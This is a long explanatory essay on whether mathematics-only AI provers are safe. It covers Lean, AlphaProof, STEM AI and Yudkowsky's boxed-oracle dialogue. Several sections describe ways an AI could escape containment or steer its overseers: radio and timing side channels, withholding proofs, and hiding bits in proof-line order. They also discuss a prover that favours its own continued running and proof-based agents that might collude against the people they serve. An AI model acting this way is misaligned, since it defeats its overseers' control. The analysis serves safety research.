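# Are mathematics-only AI systems strategically inert?

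## What does it mean to call a mathematics-only AI strategically inert?

A mathematics-only AI system trains only on mathematics, works only on mathematical tasks and outputs only mathematics. Researchers who worry about very capable AI are interested in such systems because the restriction looks like a safety measure. On this view, a system that deals only with numbers, shapes and sets has no reason to interfere in human affairs and no means of doing so. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses "STEM AI", a scheme that rests on a similar hope but also allows science and engineering.

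A system is strategically inert if it can neither gain significant power over events outside mathematics nor give such power to anyone else. Whether any strong mathematical system meets that standard has become a practical question, now that AI has helped to settle problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, certifies that the 17-million-line proof is correct.

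### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mix of prose and symbols, and they leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof uses an exact artificial language and includes every step, and each step must follow from earlier ones by the rules of a fixed logical system. A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics this way and checking each step. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a leading example, and much recent work on AI and mathematics uses it.

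Take the theorem that if two statements p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. It is about as dull as a theorem can be, and *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook of the Lean project, uses it as an opening example. One way to write it is this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  have hp : p := h.left
  have hq : q := h.right
  exact ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The top line is the formal statement, which introduces p and q as propositions, names the assumption that both are true h (the symbol ∧ means "and"), and ends with the claim to prove, "q and p". The three lines under it are the proof. The first takes the left half of h, which proves p, the second takes the right half, which proves q, and the third puts the halves together in the opposite order. Typing ⟨hp, hq⟩ at the end would give an error, because that pair proves "p and q" instead of "q and p".

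The machine can detect the difference because Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares this to ordinary numbers. Just as a quantity ρ can have the type "real number", a proof that ρ is less than 1 has the type "ρ < 1". Checking a proof then means checking that an object has its stated type, which is mechanical. Commands such as "have" and "exact" are tactics, small programs that change the list of what remains to prove. Once the list is empty, the tactics have built a complete proof object, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

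Everything outside the kernel, including any AI that suggests tactics, can be faulty without undermining the check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is kept small so that a person deciding whether to believe a proof can ignore how it was found and look only at the check. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own versions and run the same proof through several of them. Kernels do have bugs, and a Lean release note (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. The kernel also cannot check whether a definition matches what people meant. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) considers a library whose definition of integer multiplication fails to describe integer multiplication, in which case theorems about it would still pass.

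### How a prover learns

A prover is an AI system that writes formal proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a well-documented example, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its training in stages. Its neural network, which has 3 billion parameters, first learned to predict the next fragment of text in about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical writing. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

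The next stage was reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error with a reward for success. This required far more problems than anyone has written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did no harm because the resulting statements could still be proved or refuted. For each statement, the network took the current goals, proposed tactics and estimated how much of the proof remained. A search program followed the promising proposals, and Lean ran each tactic and returned either new goals or an error. Attempts that ended in a verified proof or disproof went back into training, which made the network more likely to propose similar steps next time. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because an automatic check determines the reward.

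AlphaProof's reward is simple enough to write down. Each tactic costs one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into separate parts, only the longest branch counts. Suppose one tactic divides a theorem into a part that needs two more tactics and a part that needs five. The total is

$$-1 + \min(-2,\,-5) = -6,$$

where adding up all the tactics would give −8. The rule encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. Nothing in the sum refers to anything outside Lean, and no person grades the proofs, so this stage of training does not pay for pleasing or persuading anybody. The text from the earlier stage could still have taught the network things that the reward never asks for.

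In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, for a combined silver-medal score. AlphaProof's best result on a held-out set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, was 56.1%. By September 2026, several systems had reported solving all 672 problems in the Lean version of the Putnam benchmark, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

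### Oracles, agents and human models

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) distinguishes the all-purpose oracle of safety debates from a domain-specific oracle, which people or other programs consult on a single subject. It counts computer algebra software, which solves equations and works out integrals, as a primitive "math oracle".

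An oracle can affect the world only through its user, and it could do harm by manipulating that user. Sarma and Hay quote a warning from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg that a very capable oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would win it power or freedom. To do that, it would need a human model, which is any representation inside the system of how people think, behave or judge. Hubinger thinks the main advantage of STEM AI is that it leaves out human models, because a system without them should be much worse at tricking us.

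A system is agentic if it can pursue a goal over many steps by acting on an environment. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent, and it is one by this definition, but its environment consists of hypotheses and goals in Lean, and its actions are tactics. Being an agent in this sense does not imply that it can affect a bank account or a power station.

Instrumental goals, such as getting money, gaining computing power or staying switched on, are pursued because they help with almost any final goal. Theorem proving is not obviously an exception, since a system with more processors can find more proofs. Hubinger thinks STEM AIs trained to the theoretical limit would probably have instrumental goals that conflict with people's interests, and his proposal relies on keeping real systems from reaching that limit.

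### Three claims inside one assumption

The assumption that a mathematics-only AI is strategically inert combines three claims. The first, about goals, is that the system would not pursue outcomes in the outside world. The second, about abilities, is that skill at mathematics does not bring skill at planning, persuasion, engineering or other real-world tasks. The third, about outputs, is that proofs and theorems cannot themselves do serious harm. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

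Suppose training has left a prover with a crude representation of the machine it runs on and a tendency to favour whatever keeps that machine running. The claim about goals is false of this prover. But its only skill is choosing proof tactics, none of which can operate the machine's power switch, and its theorems are about the classification of knots.

A mathematics-only AI could pursue nothing beyond the theorem it is given and publish only harmless number theory, yet have become an excellent programmer through long practice at proofs. The claim about abilities would then be false. Its owners might never discover this skill while they gave it only theorems, but a thief who copied the network and gave it a different task would.

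The claim about outputs could be false even for a system with no aims in the world and no ability outside mathematics. Such a system might find a fast method for factoring large numbers and print a correct proof that the method works. Some widely used encryption depends on factoring being slow, so anyone who read the proof could use the method to read messages protected by that encryption.

The prover that favours its own continued operation is still inert, because it has a goal but no means of pursuing it. The secret programmer and the system that produces the factoring proof are not inert, because a person can supply the goal they lack. So the claim that a system has no goals matters most when the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities is false.

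In Yudkowsky's dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob replies that its safety depends on whether she can give it a stable goal of doing nothing else. His objection has force against a system that could do something else if its goals went wrong, but very little against a program that can only choose among proof tactics.

Whether a mathematics-only AI is inert also depends on how it is used. Sarma and Hay argue that flaws in a mathematical oracle are not dangerous while people use it only for mathematics, but that a larger AI system containing the oracle might exploit them, for instance by giving its user hard-to-verify answers that serve a hidden plan. The same oracle could then be inert when a mathematician uses it directly but not when it is part of a general assistant.

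### The range of systems that people call mathematics-only

How plausible each claim is depends on what sort of system is under discussion, and the label covers some very different ones.

The purest mathematics-only systems learn from formal rules alone. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a prover that started with three axioms and one rule of inference, modus ponens, which concludes Y from X and "if X then Y". Its four possible moves were to write down any one of the three axioms or to apply the rule. Whenever a single formula remained, it was a theorem, even if it wasn't the one the program was trying to prove, so the program could learn even from failed attempts.

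The program also occasionally turned some of the theorems it had discovered into new moves, preferring general theorems that it had trouble proving again. It estimated the chance of proving a theorem again as (m + 1)/(n + 2), where m is the number of successes in n attempts. A theorem it had proved once in eight tries scored 0.2 and ranked ahead of one it had proved seven times in eight, which scored 0.8. The program found tens of thousands of theorems, as well as proofs for benchmark problems written by people, without seeing any human text. However, it worked only in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", which does not include numbers. An earlier system, described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), trained only on conjectures it set itself and also got better at proving theorems from human sources, including ten levels of a teaching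 game about the natural numbers.

Other provers are less pure than they sound. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover rebuilt "from scratch", meaning that it does not start from an existing language model. It is still trained on general mathematical text, then Lean code, then human proofs, before it begins to learn from its own proofs. AlphaProof's training data included ordinary computer code, and a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini wrote its practice problems. Strictly speaking, AlphaProof is therefore not a mathematics-only system, although it is close to what many people picture as one.

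A general language model that its developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on mathematics is much further along the spectrum. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on proofs in Lean, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded a proof only if it compiled and matched the given statement. That second stage is as purely mathematical as AlphaProof's, but models of this type were first trained on more general text. Kripner and Straka complain that provers built on a popular family of language models inherit undisclosed training text, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained the test questions. For the same reason, outsiders cannot check what it contained about people, companies or computer networks, and fine-tuning on Lean is not designed to remove any of that.

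The least restricted kind of "mathematics-only" AI is a general model that people happen to ask only mathematical questions. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, into Lean and then proved the translation correct for every possible input. Such a model is not mathematics-only in any useful sense, because the next user can ask it about something else.

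An argument about one of these systems may not apply to another. We can reasonably say that nothing in the experience of the prover with three axioms indicates that computers or people exist, since nothing in propositional logic does, but this is false of a fine-tuned language model. Likewise, an experiment in which a chatbot deceives its user provides almost no evidence about a program that has only three axioms and modus ponens.

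So far, the purer systems have tended to be weaker. On MiniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition and undergraduate problems, NanoProof solves 50.8% of the test portion, while the larger Pythagoras-Prover solves 93.0%. AlphaProof reached 99.6% without starting from a general language model, but it used more than ten thousand times as much computing power as NanoProof. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small search-based provers can keep up with large general models given the same computing power. If they cannot, the systems that are most plausibly inert will not be the ones that solve the hard problems.

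## Who has proposed mathematics as a safe use of advanced AI, and what would it be good for?

Hubinger wants a safe AI to avoid catastrophe and also to reduce the danger from other AI systems, for instance by helping with research on how to control them. He therefore counts a system that does nothing as a failure, even though it is perfectly safe. Mathematics appeals to people who hope to get both benefits from one system, because it is hard enough to need a very capable AI and seems remote enough from human affairs to keep that AI safe. The researchers who have explored the idea did so for different reasons, and several doubt that the result would be of much use.

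### Keeping people out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) object to the habit in AI safety research of making systems safe by teaching them what people want or approve of. Such teaching gives a system human models, and they argue that researchers should put more effort into systems that work well without any. Their aim was not to defend mathematics, but theorem proving is one of their examples of a task that does not depend on people.

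Their main reason is that audits of an AI are less reliable if it has a model of humans. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transit network, and engineers first test the AI on invented cities. For illustration, say that one in ten of the AI's designs is good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a two-in-three chance of being good. If the AI has learned what engineers like to see, and can make its bad designs look good enough that 60% of them are approved, the chance drops to one in seven.

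Kumar and Garrabrant admit that some of this problem remains without human models, because engineers will keep adjusting a system until its designs look right to them. Even that pressure is weak in formal mathematics, where a program checks only whether each step follows. Theorem proving is therefore close to the best case for their argument.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. OpenAI researchers once left a language model training overnight with an error that reversed the sign of its reward, so the training favoured whatever human raters liked least. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, and by morning the model wrote nothing else. The same error in a puzzle-solving system would mostly leave puzzles unsolved. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the very worst outcomes to depend on information about people, and they think a system with an accurate model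 of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them.

A system that doesn't think about people at all might also be easier to inspect, because an overseer can more easily confirm that such thoughts are absent than that they are honest.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to find a use for such a system. They do not see how even a complete solution to theorem proving would lead to a better future. Someone would have to restate each useful task without referring to people, but most useful tasks are useful because of what people want. A system may also do some tasks better with a model of human thinking. They present their arguments as reasons to explore the approach and do not claim to have settled the matter.

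### STEM AI and its four tests

Hubinger's proposal for STEM AI draws on this argument. The developer would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools, which examine the inside of a trained model, to confirm that it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Physics and engineering may be riskier subjects than mathematics, but Hubinger's four tests also apply to a system that only proves theorems.

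A training objective is outer aligned if people would like the result of a model really trying to achieve it. Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably is not outer aligned, because he expects its instrumental goals to make it "malign" at the theoretical limit of training.

Inner alignment asks whether training produces a model that pursues the rewarded objective or a different one that happened to earn the same rewards. The hope for STEM AI is that a model that never represents the outside world cannot make plans about it. Hubinger argues that a model could represent only its sandbox and still create another model that represents the world outside it. Suppose a prover finds that the quickest way to settle a family of equations is to write a learning program and run it. Inspecting the prover would not reveal what that second program will come to represent.

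To deal with this, he suggests either preventing the model from running any such search for ways to meet an objective, or making every search myopic, so that it aims at the immediate answer and ignores later consequences. He thinks either condition might be easier to enforce if the system doesn't model humans, since a system that models agents may be more likely to become one.

The other two tests are about competition. One, training competitiveness, is whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead. Hubinger left this open in 2020, when theorem provers were far weaker. AI has since solved famous problems, but this does not show that a system confined to technical subjects can keep up with a general one at the same cost.

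Performance competitiveness depends on whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Confinement rules out many of those jobs, but Hubinger thinks the remaining ones, such as working out how proteins fold or developing nanotechnology, could be worth more than anything other kinds of AI would produce. This work might cure major diseases and give the system's owners a large enough lead to invest heavily in making other AI safe.

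STEM AI cannot do that safety work. Aligning an AI with what people want requires thinking about people, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it never does. STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals with this defect. Hubinger fears that the technology it produced could make powerful AI much easier to build without making it any easier to align. One remedy would be to aim the system at inventions that might help indirectly, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but he is not sure this would work.

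### Mathematical oracles as components

Sarma and Hay have a more modest plan and a clearer use in mind. They want reliable mathematical oracles that can serve as parts of larger AI systems, and they begin with errors in existing computer algebra software. A typical program gives the integral of $x^n$ as

$$\frac{x^{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

If the user then sets n to −1, the formula divides by zero, although the correct answer is the natural logarithm of x. The program integrated first and substituted later, without checking whether the formula still applied.

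Proof assistants have the opposite weakness, since they check everything but are often poor at routine algebra. Sarma and Hay describe an experiment in which the proof assistant Isabelle and the computer algebra program Maple together proved that $n^5 \le 5^n$ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither could do alone. Isabelle set up a proof by induction, which establishes the claim for 5 and then shows that if it holds for one number it holds for the next. Maple expanded $(n+1)^5$ for the second step.

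A robust oracle of this kind could help prove that other parts of an AI system work as intended, and it would leave fewer flaws for the larger system to exploit. However, this use gives up confinement from the start, because the oracle's answers go to a system that may act on them.

### The provability oracle, one restriction at a time

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice tries to design an AI that is safe because it can do so little. Bob grants that an AI that only answers questions might be safer than one that acts, but he asks how much safer it would be and what people would give up for that safety. An AI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect the world from other dangerous AIs. A question-answerer could hardly do that unless someone asked it how to build the first kind of AI, and then the restriction would have achieved nothing.

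Alice starts by putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, but Bob points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but it could still manipulate the person who reads its answers. So she hides the existence of people from it, and Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code. Next she limits its answers to a few bits, each a single yes or no. Bob notices that the AI could signal through the time it takes to reply, so she controls the timing as well.

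Bob wonders what anybody could do with so few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would do more to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could use each answer to steer the world towards a hostile AI, and might even coordinate with AIs that do not exist yet.

In Alice's final design, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs a single bit, 1 or 0, after which thermite burns the verifier. When Alice asked about policies, the bit was the AI's opinion, so a hostile AI could lie. Now a 1 means that the theorem has a proof, even if the AI is hostile, and the AI can influence the result only by withholding a proof. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work", but says that it is now useless.

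Alice suggests asking the box about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob, who works on the mathematics of AI with reliable goals, answers that researchers in his field spend most of their time thinking up theorems and almost never know exactly which theorem they want for more than about a week. He estimates that the box would put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month ahead.

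So Alice asks whether the AI could suggest theorems, perhaps about how an AI could build trustworthy successors. This alarms Bob again, because an AI that outlines the design of other AIs has many ways to influence them, and it might hide a trick in the design that lets it take over.

### How much one checked bit can do

Bob's verdict depends largely on his standard, which is whether the box could get the world out of danger from AI. By that standard, an invention that only made mathematicians happy would still be useless. His judgement that the box might be safe assumes that the verifier has no bugs like those Lean's developers have had to fix.

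People could now build something close to Alice's design, apart from the thermite. Lean's kernel checks proofs as her verifier would, but in a different logical system, and AI can write very long proofs for it. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, used six billion tokens, or fragments of text, over eleven days to write a complete formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, according to *AIProver* (2026).

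A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue pointed out that yes-or-no answers can together reveal much more than a single fact. Suppose people want a design, written as a string of 0s and 1s, that meets some exact condition. They ask for a proof that an acceptable design begins with 0 and, if they don't get one, for a proof that one begins with 1. Then they ask about the second digit, and so on. Finding a thousand-digit design this way takes at most two thousand questions.

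The box is now far more useful, but the AI has regained some influence. Suppose the designs 01 and 10 are both acceptable. If the AI proves that an acceptable design begins with 0, people end up with 01. If it doesn't produce that proof and then proves that an acceptable design begins with 1, they end up with 10. The AI can therefore choose between the designs by declining to answer, and the same reader warned that an AI that sometimes declines could cause trouble.

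People can fix this by asking only about the acceptable design that comes first in numerical order. There is exactly one such design, so the AI can refuse to reveal it but cannot substitute another. This makes some of the theorems harder to prove, because the proofs must also show that every earlier design is unacceptable. The box is then a safe and powerful way to search for anything that people can describe exactly, but Bob's complaint remains that they rarely can.

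### Which theorem would be worth having?

In an online exchange with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone suspected that part of alignment was a mathematical problem and asked why a strong theorem prover could not solve that part without knowing anything about the universe or people. The theorem might be that there exists a function that takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action, without creating other optimisers that work against its objective. A suitable proof would supply the function.

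Soares replied that such theorems are easy to state badly. Suppose the theorem requires only that the function picks the best action when given a true description of the world. A function that compares every possible action and picks the best one satisfies this, but it would take far too much computation to run. The theorem could limit computing time, but most of the difficulty would then lie in writing the description. Nobody has a complete theory of physics, and a usable description would have to leave out most of the detail anyway. Someone would also need a way to calculate what follows from each action and to specify which outcomes are good. Anyone who could write all this down would have nearly solved alignment already and would hardly need the prover.

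Yudkowsky's example was a theorem stating that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, and will invent whatever technology this requires without destroying the world. He thought that just stating this theorem would take more than all the work needed to align an AI.

The questioner then asked for a weaker guarantee, that an AI would certainly produce the strawberries even if it destroyed the world in the process. That would be progress, because current training cannot reliably give an AI any chosen goal. It also avoids having to define what is good. But it still requires a definition of pursuing a goal, which the questioner admitted to not having. Soares doubted that anyone would find a simpler theorem that could save the world, but he did not claim to have shown that none exists.

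However, some questions about AI safety are already mathematically precise. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists open problems for mathematicians new to the subject, and the first comes from Yudkowsky's own field. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

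Two FairBots seem doomed to wait for each other forever. In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If □P stands for "P has a proof", then Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the FairBots cooperate. Yudkowsky and five co-authors published the result in 2014.

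Real programs cannot search forever, so in 2019 the researcher Andrew Critch published a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a length k. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine asks how large k must be. To find out, people could ask Alice's box for a proof that a thousand symbols are enough, then a million, and so on. The answer would matter to anyone who wanted to build AI agents that cooperate this way, though Levine warns that such agents might also collude against the people they work for.

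The history of Critch's theorem does not fit Bob's estimate of a week. In July 2026, seven years after publication, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof. A good prover could have been useful during those years. But Sol also proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. If the original version has no proof, Alice's box would have returned only a 0, which would not have shown what to change.

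Some of Levine's other problems need more work than others before anyone could give them to the box. One is to determine whether, among small neural networks that do clock arithmetic, those that are simplest in a certain geometric sense must use a method that people can read from their weights. A proof that they must would encourage researchers who hope to train AI that people can understand, while a disproof would show that a simple network isn't always readable. Another problem concerns the long flat stretches in training when a network hardly improves. The standard measure of simplicity does not apply there, so the researcher must first find a good definition, which a machine that only proves theorems chosen in advance cannot supply.

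AI did much of the work of finding these problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of them in one night while Levine slept, and Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. So AI can now help with the task that Bob said took up most of his colleagues' time. But both are general models. A mathematics-only system could not have replaced them, because it would not know what AI safety is. Levine also regards mathematics as only one part of AI safety, and thinks the question of what AI ought to do belongs to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

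Other researchers want theorems about particular machines and programs. Dalrymple (2023) hopes to combine mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes turning what a neural network has learned into formally verified code.

### What the results of 2026 change

AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was Alice's example. Bob was right that the truth of the hypothesis does not tell anyone how to give an AI stable goals.

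Alice's broader hope, that an AI could greatly advance mathematics, looks much more realistic than it did. *AIProver* lists the resolution of the Navier–Stokes conjecture, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the headline results. On August 1, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had made ten advances, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine reported. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research.

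Alice's one-bit design would lose one benefit of such results, though, because it never lets anyone see a proof and study it. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within a few days, related techniques had settled other important problems.

Even an output of just 1 would have been useful, because people who know that a problem is within reach know where to direct the models they already have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, includes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, have since proved one of Astra's results in their ordinary chat interfaces. They proved the existence of nonsofic groups, algebraic structures that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Mowshowitz thinks that asking the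 right question is often the only barrier left.

This partly supports Bob, who said all along that the hard part was knowing what to ask. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman agrees with him about mathematics as a whole. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) says that proving theorems is only part of mathematics and that its creative core is discovering and understanding concepts.

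The year's results do less to answer Hubinger's economic argument. His examples of huge gains were protein folding and nanotechnology, which a system confined to mathematics would not study. Engineers used the Navier–Stokes equations for generations without waiting for mathematicians to settle the conjecture. A mathematics-only system could plainly help mathematicians, and could help safety researchers who bring it an exact question, so "useless" is now too harsh a word for it. But nobody has yet named a theorem whose proof would do what Bob wanted.

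### What each gain in usefulness costs

Most ways of making the box more useful undo one of Alice's restrictions. If people print the proof, mathematicians can learn from it, but the AI could also hide a message in it. For example, in the short Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p", Lean would accept the line that proves p and the line that proves q in either order, so their order could carry one bit. A proof with a thousand such choices could carry a thousand bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have room for far more.

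A prover that knows nothing about people or other machines has no message to send them, so its printed proof may be harmless as long as it stays ignorant. But to propose useful theorems, an AI must learn what people find useful, and to propose theorems about safety, it must also learn about AI systems and the people they could harm. This is why Bob objects when Alice lets the box make suggestions, and why Hubinger thinks STEM AI cannot do alignment work.

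Commercial pressure points in the same direction. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on the path to superhuman AI, describes a strong economic and practical incentive to reduce human supervision and argues that the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents. The paper also treats a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. An oracle that thousands of people consult every day is therefore much less confined than one that is destroyed after settling a single theorem.

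Many of the companies paying for AI mathematics also have larger aims. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes much of their interest to a belief that combining machine learning with mathematical precision is the key to general intelligence. A company pursuing general intelligence has little reason to build a prover that cannot learn anything else.

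## Does solving hard open problems require general problem-solving ability?

Even a company that wanted a prover with no other abilities might be unable to build one. Hard open problems may demand ways of thinking that work equally well outside mathematics. If they do, any prover strong enough to be worth having would also have abilities outside mathematics. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, in an online chat that Soares moderated.

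Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined a system in which one part proposes theorems and another tries to prove them. He expected that it could become far better than any person at proving theorems without having goals about the world. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but did not seem to pursue any goals. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed practice at acting in complicated simulated worlds before they could reason.

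Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much theorem proving has in common with other tasks. People prove theorems with the same reasoning they use to make stone tools and deal with each other, so an AI's skill at theorems might carry over to making tools and manipulating people. GPT-3 did not change his mind, because he thought it worked by combining a huge number of shallow, memorised patterns.

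He compared the problem to driving. A system trained only on red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because nothing it has learned about steering and braking depends on the paint. Its engineers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not easily stop it from being able to.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set his argument out as a list, and he asked people not to present any one of his replies as his main point. Taken together, the replies that bear on mathematics amount to this:

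1. A hard problem breaks up into many smaller problems of different kinds.
2. Training will usually find a few overlapping methods that solve all of these before it finds a separate trick for each.
3. So a system that becomes good enough at hard mathematics will probably have such methods.
4. The same methods work for planning, engineering and manipulating people.
5. So the system is close to being able to do those things, even if nobody trained it to.
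6. A system that can plan well enough about the real world is dangerous, whether or not it has anything like a human desire.

Ngo summed up Yudkowsky's position as the claim that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need" a general and flexible kind of search. Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary for every possible mind. He claimed only that this is what happens by default, with the kinds of AI that people are likely to build first. Returning to his comparison, he said that someone could in principle build a red-car driver that is helpless in a blue car. His later essay *AGI Ruin*, published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says more bluntly that nobody can build such a driver, but its introduction says that none of the difficulties the essay lists is impossible to overcome in principle.

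### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky made an exception for a single theorem slightly beyond human reach. His example was the ABC conjecture, which most number theorists at the time considered unproved. It implies that if a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor and a + b = c, then c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 1 + 8 = 9, for example, those primes are 2 and 3, so c is unusually large compared with their product, 6.

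He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof. People could then try to build a "shallow mind" that learned a vast number of fairly superficial proof patterns by playing against itself. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but a wide enough memory and a deep enough search might make up for that. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

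He also thought that a general AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about one at the level of Einstein. He suggested that a separate search program, like the one in DeepMind's game player AlphaZero, could guide a prover, and that this program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. A non-agentic, superhuman prover of formal theorems could therefore be comparatively easy to build, though he allowed that it might not be.

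These are large concessions. AlphaProof, with its separate search program, is close to the design he described. But Ngo replied that he meant a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than any person, and perhaps understood nothing else. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether ordinary training could produce a mind that is both deep and narrow.

### How far search can replace understanding

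Some simplified arithmetic shows what a shallow mind can do. Suppose a prover can choose among 30 tactics at every step, and the proof it needs is 20 steps long. The number of possible sequences is

$$30^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{29},$$

which is far too many to try. If memorised patterns narrow the choice to three plausible tactics at each step, only 3²⁰ sequences remain, or about 3.5 billion. A computer can try that many, and the prover has needed no deep understanding to get there.

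Now suppose the proof is 60 steps long. Even with three choices at each step, there are about 4.2 × 10²⁸ sequences, which is again too many to search. But if the prover can guess two intermediate results, or lemmas, that divide the proof into three parts of 20 steps, it needs only about 10.5 billion attempts in total. Real search programs are much more efficient than this, but they face the same problem. On a long proof, a good choice of lemmas can save more work than any realistic increase in computing power.

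This supports the early steps of Yudkowsky's argument. He told Ngo that human mathematics is very much about goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A prover that finds long proofs must also break them up somehow, and open problems are often hard because nobody knows which lemmas to aim for. Methods that work on many problems are also more useful to a prover than tricks that work on one. Ota and colleagues gave a prover three axioms to start from, and it benefited from turning general theorems into new moves, because one such theorem can replace many separate derivations.

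But the moves it reused were facts of propositional logic, which are very general within logic but no help with anything else. So even if a prover needs general methods to solve hard problems, those methods may not be general enough for running a business or deceiving an engineer.

### Three meanings of "general"

A system might be general because it has reusable methods, because it knows about the world, or because it is disposed to act on what it knows. Yudkowsky's argument supports the need for reusable methods much better than the need for world knowledge or a disposition to act on it.

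**Reusable methods.** Mathematicians, engineers and negotiators all break problems into parts, adapt solutions from similar problems, and decide when to give up on an approach. But the outline of such a method is easy to write. A basic tree search fits on a page of code, and programmers have used it for decades. It becomes powerful when something can judge which branches are worth exploring, and that judgement is usually specific to a subject. AlphaProof's network estimates how many more tactics a proof needs, which doesn't help predict whether a customer will sign a contract.

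A better argument for transfer starts from Yudkowsky's claim that generality depends partly on the ability to learn new domains. Research mathematicians constantly meet objects that nobody has studied before, so a prover that does well at research must learn the rules of unfamiliar structures quickly. If it can do this with any set of rules, it might soon reason well about a market or a computer network that someone described to it.

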